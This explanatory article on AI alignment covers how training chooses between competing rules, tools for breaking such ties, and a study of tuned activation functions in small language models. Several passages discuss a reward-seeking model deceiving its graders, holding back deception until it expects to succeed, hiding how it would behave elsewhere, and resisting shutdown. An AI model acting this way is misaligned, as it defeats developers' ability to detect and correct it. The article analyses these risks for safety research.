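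A questioner at the talk objected that a classifier only responds to the pictures it receives, while a more capable AI may search through many possible actions. Such a search can find the rare cases where two similar rules lead to very different results, much as best-of-n selection finds the answers that a reward model scores too highly. Carlsmith agreed that this is concerning. He hopes that a model that refuses certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, will be less vulnerable than one that tries to maximise a goal.

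### Would training reach a benign rule first?

Another argument for optimism is that *gradient descent*, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights, changes the model in small steps. If skill at deceiving graders also grows gradually, a model's first attempts at deception will be clumsy, and developers who catch and penalise them would steer training away from deception. A model can instead earn reward at every step by becoming more helpful. For this to work, developers have to look for clumsy deception, for example by creating situations that tempt the model to cheat or by assigning better supervisors at random.

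The argument assumes that a model will start to deceive as soon as it is even slightly able to. But a model can learn to understand and persuade people for harmless reasons, such as correcting misunderstandings about science. If it already aims to get reward, it might consider deception, conclude that it would fail, and behave well until it expected to succeed. Developers would then see no clumsy deception that they could penalise. Skills can also improve sharply within a few steps, particularly in models with a memory that lets them learn between weight updates.

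This reply shows how the safeguard could fail, but it starts from a model that already pursues reward, so it gives no reason to think that training usually produces one. Developers who can monitor the model's reasoning may also be able to intervene if they notice it rejecting deception only because it expects to fail.

General arguments cannot settle how much the biases of people and networks overlap. Carlsmith recommends studying this directly, by training models in different ways and learning to predict how they behave in new but safe situations. He notes that the method would fail if a model deliberately hid how it would behave elsewhere, so developers would first need another way to rule that out.

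### How to break a tie on purpose

Developers can reword a prompt, change the order of training or average several reward models, but these methods do not always favour the intended rule. More direct approaches are to add examples on which the rules give different answers, ask a person which rule they meant or change the learner.

To add examples that distinguish between competing rules, a developer needs to know what the rules are and what the right answer is when they differ. If the rules depend on two yes-or-no features, there are four combinations to cover, and with ten features there are 1,024. The developer may also need more examples if the intended feature is hard for the model to extract.

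More varied data may help even when nobody knows the right answers where the rules differ. Kawata and colleagues' training sequences did not show which rule was right, but the mix of sequence lengths affected which one the model learned. A developer still has to know what to vary, because using more trigger tokens in the same task made the general rule harder to learn.

A learner can ask a person to break the tie only if it can detect that it has more than one plausible rule. Arbital explains why asking about borderline cases is not enough. Suppose a network trained to recognise tanks has learned to detect brightness instead, and it shows its user patterns of random pixels at intermediate brightness. The user sees no tanks and answers "not a tank" each time. The network then classifies only very bright pictures as tanks, and the user never learns that brightness is the issue.

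Arbital suggests looking for things the positive examples have in common that the learned rule leaves out. The system could generate pictures that satisfy its current rule and check whether they differ from the real examples. If the rule only required brightness, bright patterns of random pixels would satisfy it but look nothing like photographs of tanks, so the rule must be missing something. Another suggestion is to block the first rule and see whether the system can learn a different one from the same data. Either way, the system has to present the alternatives in a form the user can understand, and the user has to know which one is right.

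Changing the learner requires knowing which rules a new design will favour. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, show how much a small change can matter. They trained over 6,000 small language models on seven datasets covering ordinary language, computer code and school mathematics. They varied the *activation function*, a simple operation that a network applies to the numbers passing through it. For each dataset, they tuned this function during training, then froze it and trained new models from scratch, carrying over only 128 numbers.

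The tuned activation functions improved results on all seven datasets. But functions tuned for mathematics did worse than standard ones on language and code, and most did not transfer well from one type of mathematics question to another. Of the two standard functions compared, GELU did better than ReLU on language and code but worse on mathematics.

Teney and colleagues say that researchers cannot yet describe precisely how such designs differ, except by training models and comparing the results. Most measures of simplicity are hard to apply and too coarse to distinguish designs, so choosing one to suit the data is still largely trial and error. Their own models had at most 120 million weights, and they measured how well the models predicted text or answered questions, not which of two tied rules the models learned. A developer who wanted a network to learn "tank" instead of "sunny" would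 still have to try different designs and give each one a disambiguating test.
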